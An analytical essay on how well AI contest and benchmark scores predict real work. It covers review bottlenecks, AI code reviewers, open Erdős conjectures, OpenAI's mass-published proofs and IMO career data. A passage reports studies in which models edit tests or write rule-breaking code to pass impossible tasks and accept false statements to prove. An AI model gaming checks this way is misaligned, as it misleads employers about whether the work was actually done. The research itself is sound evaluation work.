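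It is harder to say whether 109 minutes is too long or too short. The graders were comparing at least two deliverables, which takes longer than reading one. But they only had to decide which was better, and nobody would hold them responsible for an error they missed. An accountant about to sign a tax return would probably look more carefully.

The formula also adds the full 404 minutes for every failure, however small. To find out how serious the failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work but the human's was stronger. In another 23%, the new rater thought GPT-5's version was better. Only about 29% were bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, one checked attempt with GPT-5 would make the work about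 2.2 times faster instead of 1.12. Much of the time counted in the original table therefore comes from requiring work as good as an expert's, and a client who would accept less would save far more time.

About 3% of the ratings were catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and suggesting something that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about one in 55 of all its deliverables would have been catastrophic. The formula adds no extra cost for these mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

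As a rough calculation, reviewing 55 deliverables at 109 minutes each takes about 100 hours and should uncover one catastrophe on average. Catching catastrophes is therefore enough to justify checking every draft if a catastrophe costs more than paying a professional for about 100 hours. A wrong diagnosis easily could. The evening-class owner might still want to read letters about late refunds before they go out, even though an insulting one probably wouldn't cost that much.

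### A company that doubled its pull requests

An employer can also change *R* by checking less when drafts arrive faster than people can check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

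By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by then. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

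| | Before the increase | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. It now handled about 310, and about 99 of those had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before.

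Reviewers didn't get faster at careful checking either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was about 73 in 2026. The company kept up mostly by letting work bypass this kind of review.

The usual warning signs barely changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary. This is fairly plausible because about half of all pull requests already received only an approval without comment before AI wrote most of the code.

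He and colleagues are more cautious. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other quality problems, because these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A merge rate is also a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient. Reverts have a similar weakness, since somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code.

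The doubling needs some qualification. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times at the level of use reached by April 2026, though some other methods gave smaller estimates. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. But the researchers couldn't measure how much the extra code accomplished. They regard the company's results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because it was an unusually favourable case, with many new code bases and no limit on spending on AI tools.

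Open-source AI projects show signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter in these projects. Human review generally declined as evidence of AI-written code increased, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no sign of AI use. AI-written pull requests were less likely to have a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may have caused it.

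### Cheaper checks and where they stop working

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats this shortage of checking as the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. In its theoretical model, computing power keeps making work cheaper to do, but the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and experience and falls much more slowly. The paper predicts that firms will move from checking everything to sampling and automated tests. It also predicts that they will spend heavily on expert checking where they have to pay for failures, as in medicine or finance, and neglect it where the harm falls on others. The software company's behaviour fits the first prediction. However, the model largely assumes that verification costs fall slowly, so how far it applies depends on how well cheaper methods of checking work.

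An employer can make its own answer key by having tests written beforehand. If the evening-class programmer writes tests for the refund rules, those tests can check every later version of the program with almost no extra work. This works well for a program that will change every month. For a one-off job, writing the tests may take as long as reading the code. The programmer also can't write them until the owner has settled the rules. Even good tests leave work for a reviewer, as METR's studies of pull requests found.

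Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a proof about Ramsey numbers, and that the proof was later confirmed in Lean. Ramsey numbers describe how large a network must be to guarantee that it contains a certain pattern. This kind of check is extremely reliable, and nobody has to retrace how the model found the argument. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The same is true of software. Programmers can prove that the refund program follows the seven-day rule in every case, but someone still has to check that this is the rule the owner wants.

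For large batches of similar work, an employer can check a random sample. OpenAI's finance team used its coding agent to review 24,771 US tax forms, totalling 71,637 pages, and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. The company doesn't give an error rate, but a sample could help estimate it. If 1% of the forms were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no wrong ones only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample would be good evidence that fewer than 1% were wrong, at about an eightieth of the cost of checking them all. However, 1% of the batch is still about 248 forms, and the sample wouldn't show which ones were wrong. Sampling suits work where errors are cheap or easy to correct later, and is much less suitable where a single error could be a disaster.

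Checking a sample of the work also requires someone who can tell whether each item is right. Catalini and colleagues point out that in corporate strategy, years may pass before anyone knows, and meanwhile a system can do well on quarterly figures that resemble success. Checking only a tenth of a company's strategic decisions helps little if each result takes five years to arrive.

The most general option is to have another AI model check the work, as the software company increasingly did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well this works for code. They searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. They built 1,000 tasks this way and another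 800 from one large company's private code.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%, so AI reviewers are improving quickly. The newer model found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure may matter more to an employer, because those bugs had got past the existing checks.

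Results on the company's private code were up to 25.5% lower. More of its bugs could be found only with knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. The agents also did worse on large, mixed changes and were sometimes misled by descriptions of what the code did. Missing context therefore limits AI reviewers much as it limits AI programmers.

An AI reviewer that finds bugs doesn't necessarily save the human reviewer time. In a controlled study cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who worked with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and took just as long. In GDPval's formula, an AI reviewer raises the quality of the check without reducing *R*, unless the person is willing to skip some of the reading. AI checks can also help before a person sees the draft. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its own documents for layout and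 other faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. By the earlier arithmetic, that would increase the speed-up for one checked attempt from 1.12 to about 1.19.

An employer that replaces human reviewers with AI also faces the risk that the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model that did the work. Catalini and colleagues warn that measured verification can then look healthy while errors accumulate. The 71.9% that Yang and colleagues report doesn't establish how serious this risk is, because the bugs they studied come from projects with histories going back to 2015, and people must have written many of them. Suppose an AI programmer leaves a bug in 10 of every 100 changes. A reviewer that catches 72% of the bugs lets about three through. If the reviewer shares the programmer's blind spots and catches only 30%, seven get through, even though the company's records show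 an automated review for every change.

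## Problems known to have a solution and problems that may not

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a short solution that uses methods they should have learned. An employer can rarely promise that. The evening-class owner might ask the programmer for a program that matches every card payment to a booking, when the payment export lacks the names or reference numbers needed to do it. Even a highly skilled programmer couldn't write that program, and the most useful thing the programmer could do is find that out early and tell the owner.

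### What a contestant gains from the guarantee

Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO, the blackboard game, shows how much it helps to know that a problem has a solution. Part of the problem is to prove that the last number greater than 1 doesn't depend on Confucius's choices. Someone who came across this game outside a contest would first have to find out whether that is true, and might play hundreds of games looking for a starting board that can lead to two different outcomes. A contestant can skip this search, and can also guess that 2026 was chosen only because of the year and drop any approach that relies on its factors.

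The guarantee also makes it reasonable to persist. If the outcome never varies, some quantity probably stays the same after every move and determines the final number. But the obvious candidates change. In the game that starts with 4 and 6, the product goes from 24 to 12 to 6, the greatest common divisor from 2 to 1, and the least common multiple from 12 to 6. After three failures, a researcher might start to doubt that any such quantity exists, but a contestant has good reason to keep looking among simple ones.

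One solution treats each prime separately. If two numbers have 2 as a factor with exponents *a* and *b*, a move replaces those exponents with the smaller of the two and their difference. This is the subtraction step in Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor, so the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of 2 on the board never changes. At the end, only one number is above 1, so its exponent of 2 must equal that divisor. The same is true of every other prime, so the starting board determines the final number. With 4 and 16, for example, the exponents are 2 and 4, which have greatest common divisor 2, so the game must end with 2², or 4.

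The neatness of this rule is also reassuring, because setters tend to choose problems with neat answers. A contestant whose algebra led to a rule with a dozen special cases would suspect a mistake.

Unlike a contest problem, an open problem may not have the solution people are looking for. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing many questions, asked about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 brought the largest member down to 0.22002 × 2ⁿ, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. A constant like that would suggest a mistake in a contest, but nobody working on Erdős's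 problem could tell whether it was close to the smallest possible.

An AI system disproved the conjecture in 2026 by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like, if the set is big enough. Erdős began working on the question in 1931, and anyone who tried to prove his conjecture in the decades between could not have succeeded.

### Decisions that a contest makes in advance

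Without the guarantee, a solver has to decide:

- whether to start, when the work may produce nothing;
- when to stop;
- whether to change the question, perhaps by settling for a special case or by trying to disprove the claim;
- which question is worth asking in the first place.

A little probability shows why stopping is so much harder to judge. Suppose a solver thinks there is a probability *q* that a problem is within reach, and that each attempt at a reachable problem succeeds with probability *p*. After *k* failed attempts, the probability that the problem is within reach is

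*q*(1 − *p*)ᵏ ÷ (*q*(1 − *p*)ᵏ + 1 − *q*).

Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of having a solution, and each attempt has a one in three chance of finding the solution if it exists. The probability that a solution exists falls to about 23% after three failures and 12% after five, and at some point the solver should do something else. In a contest, the problem is known to have a solution, so this probability stays at 100% however often the contestant fails, and failure is evidence only against the method.

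Choosing the question may be the hardest of the four decisions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. Contests, benchmarks and most collections of open problems don't test the ability to choose a question, because somebody else has already chosen it.

### From known answers to open conjectures

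Open conjectures in mathematics help isolate the effect of removing the guarantee that a problem has a solution, because they can still be stated precisely and a computer can still check a proof written in Lean.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard problems whose setters know the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026. The same month, Epoch AI published results for a pre-release version of the model on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were all open in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 unsolved ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. He chose only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

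A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must produce a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so it can succeed even if the conjecture is false. Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

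Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. These attempts don't count towards the score, but they provide some evidence about persistence. The figures come from Adamczewski and Bloom's paper and from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
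| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets with distinct totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two of the conjectures on every attempt and failed to solve most of the others. Retrying produced three more solutions. The benchmark run implies a cost of about $10,000 per solution, but across all the attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or about $44,000 each. It could have saved most of that money if someone had known beforehand which five conjectures Astra could solve.

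### What the fall from 97.6% to 3% measures

The missing guarantee of solvability does not account for the whole difference. When problems come with a guarantee, the solver knows that a solution exists, and somebody has already removed the problems that are out of reach. FrontierMath Erdős offers neither advantage. Bloom instead chose conjectures that had mostly resisted decades of human effort.

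Believing that a problem has a solution can by itself affect whether someone solves it. In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, arrived late to a statistics lecture, copied two open problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. A researcher could measure this effect in a model by giving it the same open problems twice, once with a false assurance that a short proof exists. Neither of Epoch AI's results comes from such a test.

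The filter probably matters more here. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems that its contributors have already solved with short proofs but never published. In its second round, four AI systems tried ten such problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That 70% rate is below 97.6% but much closer to it than to 3%. So AI systems can often solve new research problems when a short proof is known to exist, even with no published solution to copy.

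The requirement to use Lean also lowers the Erdős score. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument but exceed its budget while formalising it. Astra's disproof of conjecture 1 during the benchmark run exceeded the limit, at $405, though Adamczewski and Bloom don't say how much of that was spent on formalising.

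In Epoch AI's other collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, each solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can test without Lean. If the required object doesn't exist, nobody can complete the task, and the program can't detect this. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems may be unsolvable for this reason, so even a perfect solver might score 60% to 90%. The checking is also less dependable than with Lean. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could have missed correct solutions.

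Low success rates can occur alongside fast progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in its set by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

A mathematician can lose years to the wrong problem and so has a strong reason to avoid risky ones, but a model can attempt one for $300. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. These problems had short solutions all along, but nobody had been willing to risk spending time on them. The exceptions, he says, were a few famous problems that had been the subject of many papers. Cheap attempts help only when the results are also easy to check, since otherwise somebody has to read every failed proof.

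### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming progress on 372 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The figure rises to 9% if all 372 problems are counted. In September, OpenAI had announced a rate of 45%.

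Mathematicians took the best of these results seriously. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one proof would have won a human author an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

It is less clear how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence about the error rate, because so few people had read the papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them noteworthy, and only one had a formal proof,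 according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for 300 main results, about 42% of the total by its own count. But Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also attached a Lean proof to the solution it published in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Even so, mathematicians who had been working through the paper couldn't rely on the code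 to show that the written proof was correct.

Somebody has to check the results without Lean proofs by reading the manuscripts, and some are nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

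OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It says one disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Computer scientists have often taken this limit as a reason not to look for faster algorithms, and a confirmed disproof would mean that this reason was mistaken. OpenAI released a Lean proof, and a group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis will review it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The company also released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric question about rotating a needle in as little space as possible. It is withholding the third proof, 1,147 pages on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct, so outsiders can't assess it yet.

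### Published successes and unpublished failures

A company can also select tasks after attempting them, by choosing which results to publish. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of ten results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. Readers therefore can't tell whether the ten successes came from twelve attempts or ten thousand.

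The October release was better in this respect because it gave a total, but it still didn't list the problems on which the model failed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT argues OpenAI should publish those too. Mathematicians could then see whether the failures were famous problems or minor ones, and could give the same problems to other models. The 9% is hard to interpret without that list. The figure leaves out any solutions that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and it includes any published ones that turn out to be wrong.

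Failures also add to the computing time needed for each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the unsuccessful problems took as long as the successful ones, which OpenAI doesn't say, the total including failures was about 32 hours for each published result.

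Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to pose its own questions, which Litt finds the hardest part of research. The success rate would also be less meaningful, because a model that chooses its own problems can favour ones that suit it.

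FrontierMath Erdős avoids these difficulties because Bloom fixed the list before any model tried it, and Epoch AI reported the 66 failures along with the two successes. An employer reading a software vendor's case studies has the same problem as the mathematicians in August, and usually nobody will supply the total number of attempts.

### Recognising a task that can't be done

When Astra failed on an Erdős conjecture, it ran out of money without a verified proof, so the failure was clear. Most paid work has no proof checker. If the evening-class payments can't be matched to bookings, the owner depends on the programmer or the model to report that.

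Models do not reliably notice when a statement they are asked to prove is false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Competition problems may prepare models poorly for noticing false statements, since a contestant asked to prove a statement can safely assume it is true.

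Training may also contribute. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) collects questions that have no proper answer, for example because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Models with additional training in reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining to answer. Training with an answer key could well have this effect, because it never rewards the response "this can't be answered".

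In software work, a model may make an impossible task look finished. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so it could pass only by violating them, for instance by editing the tests or writing code to produce the wrong answer the tests required. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's models violated the instructions much less often when they could stop and refer the task to a person, an option an employer could easily provide.

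These models are from 2025, and the percentages may well be lower for current ones. But the 2026 models that Trinh and colleagues tested had a similar weakness when requests contained contradictions.

Empirical research has neither a proof checker nor a guaranteed solution. An experiment may show nothing, and people have to judge whether its result answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on two unpublished research questions. They did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can get the experiments to run and still not produce research that the people who know the question best will accept.

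## What contest success predicts about work, in people and in models

There is good evidence, at least in mathematical research, that people who do well in contests also tend to do well at other work. It is much more doubtful that whatever connects the two in people also connects them in models. Many readers assume it does when they expect an AI system that reaches the IMO gold-medal standard to be good at many other difficult things, as a human medalist usually is.

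### What olympiad contestants did later

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations. The average contestant scored 16 points out of 42, and about 22% went on to earn a PhD in mathematics. After allowing for country and year of competition, each additional point went with:

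- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD;
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations;
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is a mark of honour in the field;
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal.

A contestant who scored ten points more than another was about ten percentage points more likely to earn a PhD, which is a lot when the average is 22%. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

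The differences were largest for the Fields Medal. Gold medallists with a mathematics PhD were 50 times as likely to win one as PhD graduates of the ten leading mathematics programmes. That multiple is rough because only about nine of the contestants (0.2%) ever won the medal. In a later study with a colleague, Agarwal and Gaule found that roughly one in 50 IMO gold medallists wins a major science prize, 40 times the rate for MIT undergraduates.

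Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO scores predicted research output, though they had reasons to expect a weaker link. Mathematicians have to form concepts and hypotheses as well as solve problems, and IMO contestants work alone, against the clock, on problems they know have a solution. In people, the ability to do one kind of task evidently tends to come with the ability to do the other.

However, few jobs resemble an olympiad as closely as mathematical research does. Agarwal and Gaule also looked up the current employment of the 2,272 medallists. Those with higher scores were more likely to work in academic mathematics, but no more likely to have a visible job in industry. This comparison doesn't measure how well they do their jobs, so the study doesn't show that olympiad winners make better accountants or software engineers.

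Among contestants with equal scores, those from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematics publications and receive 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Weaker universities and better-paid careers outside mathematics may both have contributed to the gap.

### Norvig's remark about Google's hires

The best-known claim about programming contests comes from a talk by Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google. He said the company had used machine learning to find out what predicted good performance among its employees, and he was surprised that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berkson's paradox*, 2015). He suggested that contest winners are used to producing solutions quickly, while the job suits people who go slowly and make sure things are right.

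That may be true, but the finding would not show it, because Google could study only the people it had hired. Selective hiring can create a negative correlation among employees that doesn't exist among applicants. *Berkson's paradox* illustrates this with candidates who have two scores out of 100 and are admitted if the scores total at least 150.

Suppose 900 people apply for a job. Each has two scores of 1, 2 or 3, one for contests and one for how well they would do the work. Each of the nine possible combinations has 100 applicants, so the two scores are unrelated. The employer hires everyone whose scores add up to at least 5.

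| Contest score | Average work score, all applicants | Number hired | Average work score, those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.5 |

The contest score does not predict job performance among applicants. Among those hired, the correlation is −0.5, and people with the top contest score are worse at the job on average. This is because applicants with a contest score of 2 were hired only if they were excellent at the work, while some with a score of 3 were hired despite being average at it.

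Selective hiring can even turn a positive correlation negative. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) reports a simulation in which contest skill and useful skill were slightly correlated among applicants. When the simulated company hired perfectly, the correlation among its employees was almost 0.2. When it gave contest skill too much weight, the correlation became negative. On this explanation, a negative correlation at Google would mean that the company overvalued contests when hiring, not that practising for them makes people worse engineers.

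Some first-hand evidence supports this. Bartholomew Furrow, who later led the engineering of Google's programming contest, Code Jam, says Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017), he also points out that the study gave the winner of a major contest the same label as someone who had lost an easy regional round. It therefore compared people who listed contests on their CVs with people who didn't, which is a poor test of contest success.

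Norvig described a similar pattern in Google's interviews. According to *Interviewing* (2010), he said that one of the best predictors of a hire's success was getting the lowest possible score from one interviewer. Anyone hired despite such a score must have impressed Google in some other way.

Norvig later wrote that the correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data, so the selection effect may not be needed to explain the contest finding. His original remark is therefore very weak evidence that contest success is a bad sign. But a correlation of zero among employees wouldn't show that contests are uninformative, since the same selection effect could hide a positive correlation among applicants.

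### Sutskever's two students

Even if contest success predicts ability at work in people, it may predict it less well in models because of how they achieve it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, argued this in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described one student who practises contest programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations for more practice.

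His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A good contest result is weaker evidence of ability at other work when it took an enormous amount of specialised practice.
2. Models get their contest results through an enormous amount of specialised practice.
3. Therefore a model's contest result is weaker evidence of its ability at other work than the same result would be for a typical person.

The first premise involves the same arithmetic as the hiring example. Suppose a contest score is the sum of general ability and practice. Then among students with the same score, those with more practice have less general ability. If both students score 90, and practice accounts for 60 of the first student's points and 20 of the second's, their general abilities are 30 and 70.

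Sutskever offered no data on students, and the evidence from the IMO is mixed. Contestants surely differ in how much they train, yet their scores still predict research output. Agarwal and Gaule deliberately left open how much of a contestant's ability came from practice. They considered whether contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the IMO and so have less mathematical ability than others with the same score, which would be an instance of Sutskever's first premise. But they thought richer countries presumably had better training camps and materials, which would have the opposite effect.

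The second premise is easier to support. Ginsburg's training set contains 22,000 curated problems, far more than most contestants will ever attempt. Sutskever also suspects that developers, wanting good results on release day, inadvertently model their training tasks on the evaluations. If so, the models' practice is specialised for benchmarks in general, not only for contests.

The comparison with students has an important limit. The first student can't also use his 10,000 hours to learn to talk to clients or maintain old code. A developer can train the same model on contests, office work and customer service if it can find suitable tasks and pay for the computing. Patel suggested in the interview that developers could add environments that reward building a good application as well as winning a contest. The model would then do better at building applications because it had practised that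 too, so its contest score would still not be the reason to expect the improvement.

Practice can also improve a model's performance on other kinds of task. When Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on maths problems, it got better at programming too. Sutskever's conclusion is therefore more plausible as a claim about how much to discount a model's contest result than as a reason to ignore it.

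### A bar exam and a lawyer's job

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already questioned the comparison with people in March 2023, after OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Their argument, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, comes down to this:

1. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law. It is informative about people because they need reasoning skills to pass it, and they use those skills again at work.
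2. A model has seen so many similar questions that it may be able to pass with much shallower reasoning.
3. Therefore a model's pass tells an employer very little about how it would handle a lawyer's work.

Answering bar exam questions isn't part of a lawyer's job, and the questions resemble each other more than they resemble real cases. Training a model on old questions can therefore raise its score on new ones without making it more useful to a law firm.

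Their most striking evidence came from programming. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy problems from the contest website Codeforces from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. Given only the title of an old problem, it could produce a link to the contest where it had appeared, so it had evidently memorised at least some of the problems. This doesn't prove that it had memorised the bar exam, for which OpenAI seems to have used freshly written questions.

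The exam result itself also looked less impressive when Eric Martínez re-examined it. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers, and at the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, it would rank at the 48th percentile overall and at the 15th on the essays. Martínez argues in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that the essays, where GPT-4 was weakest, are closer to what lawyers do every day.

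GPT-4 is an old model, so the second premise has to be checked again for its successors. Recent systems have solved ICPC and IMO problems written for that year's contest, which they can't have done by recalling published solutions. That makes shallow reasoning a less convincing explanation in mathematics and programming. It doesn't show that these systems have the other abilities a lawyer needs, such as finding out what a client has left unsaid.

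Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason not to infer from a model's exam score that it will be good at legal work, but no reason to think it will be bad at it. They recommend finding out by testing models on professionals' real tasks and by studying professionals who use the tools in their jobs.

### Scores that rise together

Models' scores on different benchmarks are closely related, which we would not expect if models were like a student who had learned only one thing. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

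A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the combination of benchmarks that best accounts for the differences between models. That combination captures about half the variation, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. This resembles the finding in psychology that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and it is the best evidence that a model's contest score predicts something about its other abilities.

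But part of the correlation arises because models improve over time. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost anything, just as six-year-olds do worse than adults at arithmetic and basketball. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to correlate for this reason, and that benchmarks covering only recent models may disagree more. An employer normally chooses among recent models, so a contest ranking may be less helpful.

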